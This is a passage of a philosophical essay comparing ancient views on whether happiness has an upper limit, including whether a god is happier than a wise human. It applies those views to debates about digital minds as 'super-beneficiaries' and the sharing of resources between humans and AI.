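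Cicero's stronger argument concerns the size of the goods (IV.29–31). The Stoics said that if a wise man could live virtuously with or without an oil-flask, he would take the flask but be no happier for it. Cicero replies that nobody cares about an oil-flask, but even a wise man would face the rack very differently from the loss of a flask. He adds that a small good can still make a difference. If someone has enjoyed ten years of life, another equally enjoyable month would be a good thing, although he would still be happy without it.

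According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Antiochus posed a dilemma for the Stoics. If preferred things make no difference, the Stoics are left with Ariston's position, and a wise person has no basis for choosing. If they do give people reasons to choose, then they are goods, even if the Stoics don't call them that.

Cicero's two complaints cannot both be right. If the schools differ only in their words, Antiochus's view is as consistent as the Stoic one. Piso sees this and says that if a Stoic can be happy among things that are "irksome", a Peripatetic can be happy among evils that he considers no worse (V.78). In the *Tusculan Disputations* (V.32–33), Cicero's companion raises the same problem by reminding him of what he wrote in Book IV of *De Finibus*. Cicero answers frankly that his school is free to say whatever seems probable at the time, but this doesn't resolve the problem.

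Suppose a just and wise judge develops painful arthritis. A Stoic and a follower of Antiochus would both advise her to take a safe cure and to refuse a bribe that would pay for it. Their advice may never differ, so Cicero is right that the Stoics' new words change little in practice. But the two schools still disagree about happiness. The follower of Antiochus believes that her life is going slightly less well than before, and the Stoic believes that it is not. The Stoic also thinks that she would be mistaken to grieve over her hands, because nothing bad has happened to her. Cato seems to think the disagreement is real too, since he tells Cicero at the end of Book IV that Cicero accepts all the Stoic opinions except the terminology, whereas Cato accepts none of Cicero's.

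The Stoics are therefore more consistent than Antiochus, and they can explain why a wise person is always happy, which he cannot easily do. But they have to say that Regulus lost nothing that mattered to his happiness. Theophrastus is just as consistent. He agrees with most people about torture and bereavement, but he has to admit that a good person can be unhappy through no fault of her own. Antiochus wanted both the Stoic guarantee of happiness and the ordinary belief that misfortunes are bad. His difficulty comes from the guarantee, since one happy person can be happier than another without contradiction. If he had said that wise people are usually happy, Cicero's dilemma would have had little force.

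### How much is enough for Aristotle

Antiochus's two grades do not settle whether a happy person who keeps gaining external goods keeps becoming happier. Metellus had four successful sons, and Piso does not say whether eight would have been better. Aristotle partly answers this question by treating most external goods as equipment.

In VII.13 of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, in lines that Schwartz quotes, Aristotle argues that no activity is perfect if something impedes it. Happiness is perfect, so a happy person needs bodily and external goods, and some good fortune, to avoid being impeded by the lack of them. Aristotle says that people who call a good man happy on the rack are talking nonsense. But he warns against identifying happiness with good fortune (1153b21–25). Too much good fortune is also an impediment, and perhaps it no longer deserves the name, because good fortune is measured by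 what it does for happiness. In the *Politics* (VII.1, 1323b7–10) he says more generally that external goods have a limit, as any tool does, and that an excess of useful things either harms their owner or does him no good.

A country doctor whose patients live on scattered farms needs a horse to reach most of them. A second horse lets her go out when the first is lame. But if a patient leaves her a stable of twenty, she will spend her mornings on grooms and feed and see fewer patients than before. Past some number, more horses don't help her as a doctor. That number doesn't limit how good a doctor she can become, since she may go on getting better at diagnosis for forty years with the same two horses.

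Aristotle draws this contrast in the same chapter of the *Politics*. He says that, unlike external goods, the goods of the soul are more useful the greater they are, and that each person has as much happiness as he has virtue and wisdom. His limit therefore applies to what a happy person needs to own, whereas Epicurus's applies to pleasure itself.

The useful amount also depends on what the person is doing. If the doctor has to organise care for a whole province during an epidemic, twenty horses may be too few. Aristotle accepts this in Book IV of the *Ethics*, where he says that a poor man cannot be magnificent, because magnificence means spending large sums well, on things such as a warship for the city. So a person with greater powers might have a use for far greater resources. Some amount is enough for any given activity, but Aristotle gives no amount that would be enough for every activity.

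Later Peripatetics disagreed about whether external goods are only equipment. According to Sharples, Stobaeus preserves a Peripatetic account that rejects Critolaus's definition and holds that virtuous activity uses bodily and external goods but does not have them as parts. Sharples also discusses a set of 37 arguments against the Stoics, attributed to the Aristotelian commentator Alexander of Aphrodisias. One is that having the art of pipe-playing is different from playing the pipe, so happiness cannot consist merely in possessing virtue. Another is that a person needs working senses to act virtuously. David Sedley has suggested to Sharples that the Stoics would call someone virtuous even if all his senses had failed, provided he still had his reason. An Aristotelian can accept this and still question what such a person is able to do.

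The comparison with tools works well for money and horses, but less well for some of the other goods that Aristotle thinks a happy life needs, such as beauty and good children. John Cooper tried to extend it by arguing that beauty gives people more occasions for virtue, since a beautiful person has many admirers and so more chances to show self-control. Schwartz replies that an ugly person whom others bully has more chances to show patience. If beauty and children matter for their own sake, their usefulness cannot explain why having more of them would ever stop making a person happier. Another successful son would not have given Metellus any more means to act, but few parents would say that a son's success pleases them because it gives them such means.

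## Is a god happier than a wise human being?

A god, as most Greeks imagined one, needs no equipment, never falls ill and never dies. If health, wealth or a long life made a happy person happier, a god should be happier than the wisest human being. Most Greeks and Romans assumed that the gods were happier. Plutarch says in the *Moralia* that, in the common idea of the gods, they differ from human beings most in happiness and virtue. The gods therefore gave ancient philosophers a test case, as artificial minds do now, of a being whose life might be far better than any human life. Aristotle thought that a god is happier than any human being. The Stoics denied it, and so, on most of the surviving evidence, did Epicurus.

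### Zeus and Dion

The Stoic Zeus is the reason that runs through the universe and orders everything in it, not the jealous king of the gods in Homer. He is also the only indestructible god. The Stoics thought that fire periodically consumes the universe and, as Plutarch puts it, melts the other gods as if they were made of wax or tin.

Chrysippus held that even Zeus does not exceed Dion (a stock name, which Harold Cherniss translates as "Tom") in virtue, provided that Dion is wise. According to Plutarch, Chrysippus also held that Zeus and Dion benefit each other equally. Benefit in the Stoic sense concerns a person's virtue, not their health or harvests, so a wise human's activity benefits a god just as a god's activity benefits a wise human. In the handbook of Stoic ethics copied by Stobaeus (II.98–99), Chrysippus says that even a moment's happiness does not differ from that of Zeus, and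 that Zeus's happiness is no more choiceworthy or majestic than a wise person's.

A Stoic who accepts the argument from perfection has to agree that a god is no happier than a wise human being. If Zeus were happier than the wise Dion, either something besides virtue would contribute to happiness, which Stoics deny, or Zeus's reason would be in better order than Dion's. In the second case, Dion's reason would contain a fault, and he would not be wise.

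Seneca says in *On Various Aspects of Virtue* that right reason is "single and of but one kind". This rules out the possibility that a god's perfect reason is greater than a human's, as one full jar can hold more than another. He allows that the virtues of plants and animals differ in worth, because they grow and decay, but he thinks that one rule applies to the virtues of reason. So the equality of Zeus and Dion depends on the claim that reason is the same in every being that has it.

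Zeus surely knows more than Dion, since he knows everything fate will bring, while Dion cannot tell whether he will have a fever next week. Epictetus quotes Chrysippus as saying that, as long as the future is unclear to him, he holds to whatever is better suited to getting things that accord with nature, such as health. But if he knew that fate required him to be ill now, he says, he would set out to be ill. More knowledge would change what a wise person selects, but not how well he selects. Similarly, two judges may reason equally well from different evidence. Even so, most people would rather be the judge who has seen all the evidence, and Aristotle would say that understanding more is itself part of living better.

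Zeus and Dion differ most in the scale of their actions, and Chrysippus's remarks on this left him open to criticism. In his tract on Stoic self-contradictions, Plutarch quotes him as saying that it would be silly to praise someone for bravely enduring a fly bite, although the act comes from virtue. Yet in the third book of *On Nature*, Chrysippus says that good men may boast of their lives just as Zeus may of his, because Zeus exceeds them in nothing. Plutarch argues that if some virtuous acts deserve more praise than others, good deeds are not all equal. By the same reasoning, ordering the heavens should count for more than enduring a fly bite.

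Seneca answers this kind of objection in his seventy-third letter. He cites Quintus Sextius, a Roman philosopher of the first century BCE, who used to say that Jupiter can do no more than a good man. Seneca admits that Jupiter has more to give to human beings, but says that the richer of two good men is not the better one. If two pilots are equally skilled, the one with the larger and finer ship is not the better pilot. This is a good reply to the claim that Jupiter is more virtuous because he governs more. But it leaves open whether his life is better, since the pilot of a great ship may do something more worthwhile than an equally skilled pilot of a rowing boat. To rule that out, Seneca needs the Stoic claim that only virtue is good.

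Seneca allows Jupiter only one advantage over a wise man, which is that he is good for longer. A wise man does not think less of himself because his virtues last a shorter time, and a wise man who dies older is no happier than one who dies younger. A god therefore surpasses a wise man in age but not in happiness. Seneca even gives the human being a slight advantage, since Jupiter and the wise man are equally indifferent to possessions, but Jupiter cannot use them, whereas the wise man does not want to. Cicero's Stoic spokesman in *On the Nature of the Gods* (II.153) says that a good human life falls short of the gods' only in immortality, which has nothing to do with living well.

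In *On Providence* Seneca tells good men that they can surpass god, because god cannot suffer, while they endure suffering and rise above it. Taken literally, this contradicts the equality he defends in the letter. It is better read as encouragement, like his remark that harsh goods might rank above pleasant ones.

Plutarch objects that if a wise human being is as happy as a god, as the Stoics claim, then a wise man so ill and mutilated that he takes his own life must be as blissful as Zeus the Saviour. This is a problem for the Stoics because they treated the conceptions all people share as a test of truth, and had criticised Epicurus for violating the common idea of the gods by denying providence. They could reply that people share the idea that the good is beneficial, and go wrong only when they apply it to health and long life. But they would then give up much of their appeal to what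 people ordinarily think.

Plutarch's other complaint is harder to answer. He says that by the Stoics' own account the wise man, who is as happy as Zeus, does not exist and never has, whereas countless people live in extreme misery under Zeus's perfect government. Since misery has no degrees either, Zeus could not make these people any worse off even if he wished to harm them. The doctrine therefore puts nearly every actual person as far below Zeus in happiness as possible.

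### Barley cake and water

Epicurus thought that many more people could equal Zeus in happiness. In *Vatican Sayings* 33, he says that the flesh cries out not to be hungry, thirsty or cold, and that anyone who has these things and expects to go on having them could rival Zeus in happiness. The manuscript lacks the name "Zeus", which editors restore from parallel reports. Aelian, a Roman writer of the early third century CE, says that Epicurus was ready to compete with Zeus if he had barley cake and water. Seneca also reports the boast in his twenty-fifth letter.

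The boast follows from the limit on pleasure. An Epicurean god is blessed and indestructible, and has no troubles, so his pleasure consists in freedom from pain and disturbance. A human being who is free from both has reached the same limit. Drinking nectar would only vary the god's pleasure, not increase it. In the *Letter to Menoeceus*, which Diogenes Laertius copied, Epicurus promises that a person who practises his teaching will live "as a god among men". Lucretius admits that reason cannot remove every trace of a bad temperament, but thinks the remaining traces are too slight to prevent anyone from living a life worthy of the gods.

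The words about expectation point to a remaining difference. A god cannot lose his blessedness, but a person who has enough to eat can still develop a bladder stone, as Epicurus did. In *Vatican Sayings* 31 he says that people can make themselves safe against other things, but that where death is concerned they all live in a city without walls. He did not think this makes a wise person less happy, because death is nothing to her. Illness, however, is painful. She therefore equals a god in happiness while she is at the limit, but nothing guarantees that she will stay there.

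Cicero argues in *De Finibus* (II.88) that if eternity adds nothing to happiness, Jupiter is no happier than Epicurus, since both enjoy the highest good. Epicurus's pain need not make him less happy, since he claimed that a wise man would find it pleasant even to be burned. Cicero asks why, in that case, Epicurus calls god eternal as well as blessed. Epicurus could answer that people's idea of a god includes both properties, and that eternity need not add to blessedness. That answer is consistent, though it makes a god's immortality much less enviable than most Greeks supposed.

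### Two kinds of happiness

A report in Diogenes Laertius seems to contradict the boast. In a list of Epicurean opinions just before the *Letter to Menoeceus* (X.121), he says that there are two kinds of happiness. The highest, such as a god enjoys, cannot increase, while the other allows pleasures to be added and subtracted. On the most obvious reading, gods have the first kind and human beings the second. Don (2021) reads it this way in *Collecting Ancient Instances of the Argument*, a post on an amateur forum about Epicurus, saying that the gods are "filled up" and mortals can only work towards their condition.

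This reading is hard to reconcile with Epicurus's words, since he makes no exception for human beings when he sets a limit on pleasure. If people could only approach the gods' condition, his boast about barley cake and his promise of living as a god among men would both be exaggerations.

The Greek wording, which the web page *two kinds of eudaimonia* prints beside three English translations, allows a better solution. The highest happiness is the kind "such as" (*hoia*) belongs to a god, and a speaker can use "such as" to give an example without excluding others. A doctor who describes perfect eyesight, such as a young pilot has, does not mean that only young pilots see perfectly. On this reading, a wise person at the limit of pleasure has the highest kind of happiness too. This kind lacks *epitasis*, an increase in intensity, while the other kind changes by gaining and losing pleasures.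 Diogenes also uses the word *epitasis* when he reports the Stoic view that goods have no degrees.

*What Are The Possible Reasons (And Of These, The Most Likely)* (Cassius, 2023), another post on the same forum, asks whether the highest level of human happiness has to be lower than the gods' just because theirs never changes. It does not, because a constant level of happiness may be no higher than one a human reaches temporarily.

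Someone must still have the second kind of happiness, most likely a person whose life is good but not free from pain. Epicurus says that long illnesses allow more pleasure than pain in the flesh (*Principal Doctrines* 4). Someone with such an illness has not reached the limit of pleasure, but she is doing well on balance and would do better if the illness eased or a friend came to talk. This would also explain how Epicurus could call the last day of his life blessed while his disease was at its worst. Konstan's account of pleasure fits this reading, since he thinks that a healthy state can be partial before it is complete.

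Alternatively, the highest happiness might consist in katastematic pleasure, the pleasure of a settled state, and the other kind in the kinetic pleasures that come and go. One person could then have both. But a honey cake would then add to happiness of the second kind, although Epicurus says that such things only vary a pleasure that is already complete. A defender might reply that the cake adds one more pleasure without making the person's pleasure greater. Mitsis's view that the two kinds of pleasure do not share a scale would support this reply, but a single sentence in Diogenes is weak evidence for such an elaborate interpretation. Diogenes wrote some five centuries after Epicurus and gives no argument for the sentence. Since it can be read in a way that agrees with what Epicurus himself wrote, that reading is more likely.

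Scholars also disagree about what an Epicurean god is. Long and Sedley argue that the gods are ideals that people construct by imagining a blessed life without end. Konstan defends the traditional view that they are living beings. If Long and Sedley are right, a person who rivals Zeus is living up to a human ideal rather than equalling a real being. On either view, a god's life contains no pleasure greater than human beings can reach.

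### Aristotle's god

Aristotle compares gods and human beings by what they do. In *Nicomachean Ethics* X.8 he argues that it would be absurd for gods to make contracts, return deposits, or face dangers because doing so is noble. They have nobody to be generous to, and it would be tasteless to praise them for resisting bad appetites. Yet everyone supposes that they are alive and active, not asleep like Endymion, the young man in the myth who never wakes. Aristotle concludes that their activity must be contemplation. Unlike the Stoic Zeus, his god therefore does not share Dion's justice and courage, and human beings resemble the god only when they contemplate.

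Human beings cannot think for long without tiring. Aristotle explains at VII.14 (1154b20–31) that nothing is always pleasant to us because our nature is not simple. What suits one part of us goes against another, as when a student is absorbed in a problem and her back begins to ache. A being with a simple nature would always find the same activity most pleasant, so god always enjoys a single, simple pleasure. Aristotle quotes Euripides' line that change is sweet in all things and attributes this to a defect in us. Epicurus thought that variety adds nothing to the greatest pleasure, while Aristotle treats the need for variety as a sign that a creature falls short of the best.

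In *Metaphysics* XII.7 (1072b14–28) Aristotle says god's life is like the best that human beings have for a short time. He then separates duration from degree. It is wonderful if god is always as well off as we sometimes are, and more wonderful still if he is better off. Ross translates the next remark as "God is in a better state", but the Greek is only "he is so", which leaves some doubt about which possibility Aristotle means.

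On the more modest reading, an astronomer who finally understands an eclipse is, for an hour, as well off as a god. The Stoics said something similar of Dion, but Aristotle, unlike them, thinks it matters that the hour ends. On Ross's reading, even her best hour falls short of a god's happiness. His reading agrees better with *Nicomachean Ethics* X.8, where Aristotle says that god's activity surpasses all others in blessedness, and with the surrounding lines of the *Metaphysics*, which connect the highest thinking with the highest object.

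Whether Aristotle's god is happier than a wise human being also depends on what happiness includes. Gier explains in the teaching notes *Eudaimonia or Makarios* that if human happiness contains many goods, it differs in quality from that of the gods, who have only contemplation. If it consists in contemplation alone, as Richard Kraut holds, gods and human beings have the same kind of happiness, and more contemplation makes anyone happier. Kraut's view therefore puts both on a single scale with god at the top. The other view makes the two lives hard to compare, since a god has neither friends to help nor fears to overcome. Aristotle seems to have the single scale in mind when he says in X.8 that happiness extends just as far as contemplation does.

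Aristotle and the Stoics cannot refute each other without assuming a measure of happiness. A wise human such as Dion can be as happy as Zeus if the measure is freedom from fault, since he makes no mistakes about anything within his reach, but not if it is the fullness of an activity, since there is far more that he does not understand. Aristotle's measure seems better, for the same reason that a fugue seems a greater achievement than an equally faultless nursery tune.

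### Refusing to become a god

Aristotle doubts that a person should want a god's life for herself or her friends, even if it is much better than a human one. In *Nicomachean Ethics* VIII.7 (1159a5–11) he asks whether people wish their friends the greatest goods, such as being gods. If that wish came true, they would lose their friends, because gods are too far above human beings to be friends with them. He answers that we wish good things to a friend for the friend's own sake, so the friend must remain the sort of being he is. We can wish him the greatest goods a human being can have, though perhaps not all of them, since each person most wants good things for himself.

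At IX.4 (1166a19–23) Aristotle applies the same thought to a person's wishes for himself, saying that nobody would choose to have every good on condition of becoming someone else. He adds that god already possesses the good, apparently meaning that god's having it does nothing for anyone else. Suppose a shepherd turned into a being who contemplates the heavens forever and remembers neither his family nor his hills. The new being would be happier than the shepherd was, but it is doubtful that the change would have done the shepherd any good.

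This seems to conflict with X.7, where Aristotle urges people not to limit themselves to human thoughts but to make themselves immortal as far as they can. Part of his answer is that each person is most truly their intellect, a claim similar to one he makes at IX.4. If so, someone who contemplates more becomes more fully herself. Gier objects that Book X defines human beings by their intellect alone, after the earlier books treated them as composites of reason, emotion and body. Aristotle needs the composite view to claim that becoming a god means becoming someone else, but he needs the intellect view to claim that contemplation is a person's own highest good. The phrase "as far as they can" eases the tension without removing it, because he never says how far a person can go before she stops being the one who benefits.

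On Aristotle's account, human happiness can be complete even though a god's is greater. This is partly because he is looking for a good that human beings can share in, and partly because nobody is deprived of a good that she could have only by ceasing to exist.

### Limits for humans and limits for every rational being

If the Stoics are right, their limit on happiness applies to every being that has reason. They derive it from what it is for reason to be in perfect order, so it makes no difference whether the being has a body, how long it lives or how much of the universe it controls. Once a being is wise, it can use greater powers well, but they will not make it happier. This holds only if virtue is the only good and reason can be perfect in only one way.

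Epicurus's limit applies even more widely, since it concerns pleasure and pain, which animals also feel. Only the ease of reaching it is specific to humans. A creature that was always cold or hungry could need enormous resources to reach the level that a person reaches after a plain meal, and it would then be no happier than that person.

For Aristotle, most of the limits belong to human beings, who tire, need food and friends, die, and can think without interruption only for short periods. God has none of these limits, yet his happiness cannot increase either. In *Metaphysics* XII.9 Aristotle says that god's thinking does not change because any change would be for the worse. So he does believe in a happiness that nothing could improve, but he places it far above the best human life. He gives no reason why a being could not fall somewhere between the two.

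## What an upper limit would mean for super-beneficiaries

Modern philosophers have described beings whose lives would fall between the best human life and the life of Aristotle's god. In 1974 the American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined a "utility monster", a creature that gains far more from other people's sacrifices than they lose. Utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone "in the monster's maw" to increase total well-being. Nozick thought this unacceptable and considered the monster an embarrassment for utilitarians.

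Stroppa recounts in *The Monstrous Conclusion* that Derek Parfit called the utility monster "a deep impossibility". Parfit thought that its life would have to be better than the laws of nature allow, so nobody can imagine it even dimly. Stroppa replies that it is unclear why the laws of nature should rule out arbitrarily great welfare. The Epicureans and the Stoics would have agreed with Parfit that the monster is impossible, but because of what happiness is rather than because of the laws of nature.

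In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that engineers could one day build such beings as digital minds, meaning machine minds that can reason and have experiences and desires. They find the word "monster" insulting and use "super-beneficiary" instead, which they define as "a being that is superhumanly efficient at deriving well-being from resources". They describe nine ways digital minds might become super-beneficiaries. Such minds could reproduce faster than humans, live more cheaply, think faster, spend more of their time in pleasant states, feel more intense pleasures, have wants that are easier to satisfy, have stronger wants, have more of goods such as knowledge and friendship, or be of a more efficient size. With so many paths, they think at least one will probably work.

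This definition concerns how efficiently a being gains happiness, not how happy it can become. Even if every car had the same top speed, one car could reach it on a tenth of the fuel another needs. Similarly, a digital mind could be a super-beneficiary without ever being happier than a happy human. An upper limit on happiness therefore would not rule out super-beneficiaries, though it may mean that they would be less extraordinary than Nozick's monster.

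*Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025) defines super-beneficiaries by the level of welfare they can have, as digital minds with over 1,000 times the welfare capacity of a typical human. The survey asked 67 people with expertise in digital minds, AI, philosophy, forecasting and related fields what share of all digital minds' welfare would belong to such beings ten years after the first digital mind, assuming that the first was a machine-learning system created by 2040. The most common answer was 0%, the median 7.5% and the mean 23.1%. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably contains too many people who consider digital minds likely or important.

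The low forecasts give little support to an ancient limit, because many participants doubted that anyone could build such minds within ten years, or that companies would have a commercial reason to. Only some questioned whether "1,000 times a human's welfare" means anything. Participants also argued that a digital mind's welfare has no clear upper limit, since without biological constraints it might not level off near the human range. But Epicurus and the Stoics did not derive their limits from human biology, so removing biological constraints would not remove those limits.

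### Minds that feel or achieve more

An upper limit most directly affects the path of more intense pleasure, which Shulman and Bostrom call "hedonic range". They argue that evolution favored extremely intense pains more than extremely intense pleasures, because an animal that stays in a fire for a few moments may lose every chance to reproduce, while no single meal or mating has so much at stake per second. Engineers would not be bound by this difference and could design minds whose best pleasures were as intense as the worst torments.

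An Epicurean can accept every step of this argument except the last, because he thinks the engineered bliss would only vary a pleasure that was already complete. This reply depends on the Epicurean claim that pleasure has a limit. It also protects humans less if Knutsson is right that the limit is complete undisturbedness, because engineers might then build minds that feel better than any human ever has without exceeding that limit.

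*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaches a similar limit from a modern problem, the notoriously hard one of comparing the intensity of pleasures in different minds. According to the post, one of the best solutions implies that the greatest pleasures of all minds capable of pleasure are equally intense. A commenter replied that someone could digitally copy a human brain and then alter the copy step by step, making its experiences more intense each time. The commenter also imagined one person whose worst pain is 20 times as intense as his greatest pleasure and another whose worst pain is 40 times as intense as his. If their greatest pleasures were equally intense, their worst pains could not be. The author conceded that this probably defeats the simple version of the proposal.

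Shulman and Bostrom consider another natural maximum, a pleasure that takes up a mind's whole attention and overrides every other concern. They suggest that even at this maximum, a larger mind might be "more conscious" and so contain more of this pleasure. An Epicurean can reply that size makes no difference, because a whale without pain is no freer from pain than a mouse without pain. A Stoic can reply that perfect reason is the same in every being that has it.

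Shulman and Bostrom ask whether welfare rises faster or more slowly than the cost of building a larger mind. If it rises faster, a few giant minds would produce the most welfare, and if it rises more slowly, vast numbers of tiny ones would. If happiness has an upper limit, enlarging a mind beyond the size it needs to reach that limit adds no welfare, so someone who wanted the largest total would build the smallest minds that could reach it. This is awkward for an Epicurean who cares about totals, because a well-fed mouse that fears nothing may have reached the limit of pleasure, and a mouse is much cheaper to feed than a human. Epicurus did think that the mind reaches its own limit of pleasure by reasoning, but only because reasoning removes fears that a mouse does not have.

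Stronger desires are a less promising way to become a super-beneficiary, even apart from the ancient views, as Shulman and Bostrom partly admit. Economists represent a person's preferences with numbers that predict her choices. Multiplying all the numbers by 1,000 would not change the predictions, so a digital mind's choices alone could not show that it wants things more strongly than humans do. Philosophers can add other evidence of strength, such as emotion, but Epicurus would deny that satisfying a desire does more good because the desire is stronger. Of the ancient speakers, Callicles is the one who would welcome a mind with enormous desires.

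Shulman and Bostrom suggest that a digital mind could begin life with extensive moral knowledge and a perfect motivation to do right, so that it never did anything wrong, whereas every adult human has a record of wrongdoing. For a Stoic, such a mind might be a sage, in which case it would be as happy as Zeus or the wise Dion, and no happier. But the Stoics thought that sages were extremely rare and that everyone else was miserable, so a digital sage would still be happier than almost every human. A factory that produced a thousand of them might create more happy beings than the whole of human history.

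Shulman and Bostrom also consider an Aristotelian view, on which a being flourishes to the degree that it realises its *telos*, here meaning its essential nature. They think digital minds could flourish as much as humans and probably somewhat more, but they find it "less clear" how to understand "radically superhuman flourishing". Their doubt makes sense if a being's flourishing is judged only against others of its kind. A redwood does not flourish more than a healthy oak just because it is taller.

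Aristotle, however, also compared the happiness of different kinds of being by how fully they contemplate. By that standard, a digital mind would be far happier than any human if it understood far more and could think for centuries without tiring. This gives radically superhuman flourishing a fairly definite meaning, and makes Aristotle the least useful of the three for anyone who wants to rule out superhuman welfare.

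His view that external goods are useful only up to a point does not help much either. A digital mind thinks using computer hardware, so more hardware might always let it think more or better.

### Minds that live faster

Computers switch millions of times faster than human neurons fire, so Shulman and Bostrom think humanlike digital minds could run at least thousands of times faster than human ones. At a thousand times human speed, a mind would experience a thousand years in one calendar year. They hold that this subjective time is the right measure of how much a being gains from a longer life.

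For Epicurus and the Stoics, more time, whether subjective or calendar, does not make a happy being happier, so the fast mind gains nothing from its speed once it is happy. Aristotle thought happiness required a complete life, but such a mind could live through eighty subjective years in about a month.

Mogensen (2023), in *Welfare and Felt Duration*, gives a modern argument against counting subjective time that does not depend on any ancient view of happiness. He agrees that a pain is worse the longer it lasts, but doubts that how long it feels is what matters. He discusses reports of time slowing down in emergencies. One student, whose steering failed at 60 miles per hour, felt that the car took five minutes to stop, when it took a few seconds. On one explanation, people in danger think much faster than usual, so outside events seem slow by comparison. Mogensen finds this explanation plausible,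 but sees no reason why a pain should be worse merely because the sufferer's thoughts race while it lasts.

He also considers the theory that experience consists of separate frames, like a film, and that an event feels longer when it fills more of them. He does not think this theory makes felt length matter in itself either. He leaves open whether clock time is the right measure, but finds that view more plausible than it first appears.

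If clock time is the right measure, thinking faster does not give a mind more welfare in a year. A fast digital mind is somewhat different from the emergency cases, though. The student in the car had a few seconds of racing thoughts, while a copy of a human mind might get through a career, a marriage and an old age in a month. Many readers will find it easier to believe that the racing thoughts don't matter than that the copy has had only a month of life, though Mogensen argues against relying on intuitions about digital copies.

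His argument, unlike the ancient ones, applies equally to pleasure and pain. If he is right, a fast mind in pain suffers no more than a slow one over the same hour. Epicurus would find this harder to say, because he thought the length of a pain mattered.

### Minds that are cheap, numerous or contented

An upper limit on happiness would not change the amount of resources a being needs to live. Shulman and Bostrom imagine ten digital minds that could live for a year on the energy that keeps one human alive for a month. These minds would get far more happiness from the same energy than humans do, even if each was only as happy as a contented person.

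Copying does not depend on a high level of happiness either. Software is easy to duplicate, so a few digital minds could soon become billions. According to the forum post, this is not really a path to becoming a super-beneficiary, since having many copies does not make any one of them more efficient. That follows from the definition, but many ordinary claims can compete for resources as seriously as one enormous claim.

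Digital minds could also spend more of their lives near the limit. Shulman and Bostrom note that hunger regulates the pleasure of eating, that boredom wears down most enjoyments, and that evolution gave people much suffering that is hard to avoid. They call the possible improvement "hedonic skew". Epicurus has no reason to reject it, since a mind free from pain and worry all its life would live much as he thought the gods do. According to the forum post, a mind that never grew bored might repeat one pleasure forever and miss other goods. This would have worried Aristotle less, because he saw the need for change as a defect.

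The remaining path is to give a mind wants that are easy to satisfy. Shulman and Bostrom mention a mind that wants there to be at least fourteen stars, or a particular red button to be pressed once. This looks like an extreme version of Epicurus's advice to want little. He would probably ask whether the mind was aware of its condition and could trust it to last. If both were true, he would have trouble explaining why it was not happy. Aristotle and the Stoics would deny that it was happy, because wanting a button pressed has nothing to do with virtue. They would say the same if happiness had no limit, since their answer depends only on their view of what the good is.

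### A thousand units of resources

Suppose that every being's greatest possible happiness is 1. A human needs 10 units of resources to reach it and a digital mind needs 1, and happiness rises steadily with resources up to that point. If there are 1,000 units, 50 humans and 50 digital minds, the humans need 500 units and the digital minds need 50, so everyone can be as happy as possible with 450 units left over. Because of the limit, the two groups don't have to compete for resources, even though the digital minds are ten times as efficient.

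Without the limit, anyone who wanted the largest total happiness would give all 1,000 units to digital minds, because each unit adds 1 to a digital mind's happiness but only 0.1 to a human's. Even a single digital mind could use them all, like Nozick's utility monster.

The limit helps the humans even when resources are scarce. With only 300 units, someone maximising the total would first give the digital minds the 50 units they need to reach the limit. That would leave 250 for the humans, enough for 25 of them to reach it too.

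But if anyone may copy the digital minds, their combined needs have no limit. The original 1,000 units could support 1,000 digital minds or 100 humans, so each human at the limit takes the place of ten digital minds. Keeping all 50 humans at their best takes 500 units and leaves enough for 500 digital minds, for a total of 550 instead of 1,000. The limit keeps a single being from using up the resources, but someone who cares only about the total would still replace the humans with digital minds, even though no digital mind is happier than the humans are.

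A further question is whether the copies matter before they exist. Shulman and Bostrom discuss the view that people have reason to make existing people happy but none to create happy people. On that view, nobody needs to make room for copies that don't exist yet. Shulman and Bostrom object that a strict version gives people no reason to protect future generations from climate change, a conclusion most people would reject. Once the copies exist, the question no longer arises, and they have needs like anyone else's.

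The most important decision may therefore be who can copy digital minds. Shulman and Bostrom compare copying to a reactor that could turn garden debris into a baby every few minutes. They think societies with such a reactor would restrict reproduction, perhaps by making parents deposit enough money to support each child. If such rules would be fair for humans, similar rules might be fair for digital minds. An upper limit on happiness would make these rules more effective, since digital minds could not use up all resources by each wanting more.

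### What humans would lose

Shulman and Bostrom propose a compromise in which super-beneficiaries get 99.99% of resources and humans get 0.01%. To a utilitarian, this is about 99.99% as good as giving the digital minds everything. Shulman and Bostrom suggest it might be at least 90% as good for humans as keeping everything, because an economy run by digital minds would be so much richer than today's. The forum post criticizes them for not explaining the 90% and suggests they may be assuming that people gain less and less from further wealth.

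An Epicurean could explain this compromise and make it easier to accept. If 0.01% of resources is enough to keep everyone fed, warm, healthy and unafraid, humans lose no happiness by giving up the rest. But this also means that humans could not complain of lost happiness if someone took the other 99.99%.

AI Frontiers' *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), an opinion essay hostile to utilitarianism, describes the compromise as one in which humans "get to live in a terrarium". The essay warns that utilitarians at AI companies might accept a risk of human extinction for the sake of blissful AIs. Part of that worry is that AIs might feel far more pleasure than humans, which an upper limit would prevent. But AIs might still be far more numerous, so the rest of the worry would remain. Epicurus also gives humans a reason to worry about the terrarium itself, because he thought that the highest joy depends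 on a trustworthy expectation about the future, and people who depended entirely on the goodwill of machines might not have one.

If, as the Stoics held, wealth and food add nothing to happiness, then no being can be good at turning them into happiness, and nobody is a super-beneficiary in Shulman and Bostrom's sense. A utility monster would have no special claim on other people's food. But people who lost their food to it would also lose no happiness, and by strict Stoic standards the loss would not harm them.

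Suppose a government considers turning farmland over to data centres for digital minds. A Stoic minister could not argue that the digital minds would benefit more than the farmers, or that the plan would harm the farmers. She could say that food and land are worth selecting, and that taking them from their owners would be unjust. This may be a better way to decide than comparing amounts of happiness, but it depends on the Stoic view of justice, because the Stoic limit on happiness supports neither side.

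Aristotle can say that the farmers suffer a loss, because they need land and food to live and act well. But he then has to allow that some other being might use those resources to live a much better life.

The example of the thousand units also adds up happiness across different beings, which the ancient schools did not set out to do. If happiness is like the validity of a proof, it cannot be added up this way, since a thousand valid proofs are no more valid than one. Someone who accepts this can deny that 1,000 happy digital minds have more happiness in total than 100 happy humans.

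But the first world still contains more happy beings, just as a longer book can contain more valid proofs. A person deciding how many minds to create might reasonably care about that number without believing that happiness comes in amounts. Ancient ethics gives her neither a rule that more is better nor a reason to be indifferent, which makes the argument from copying less certain but does not refute it.

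### Misery below the limit

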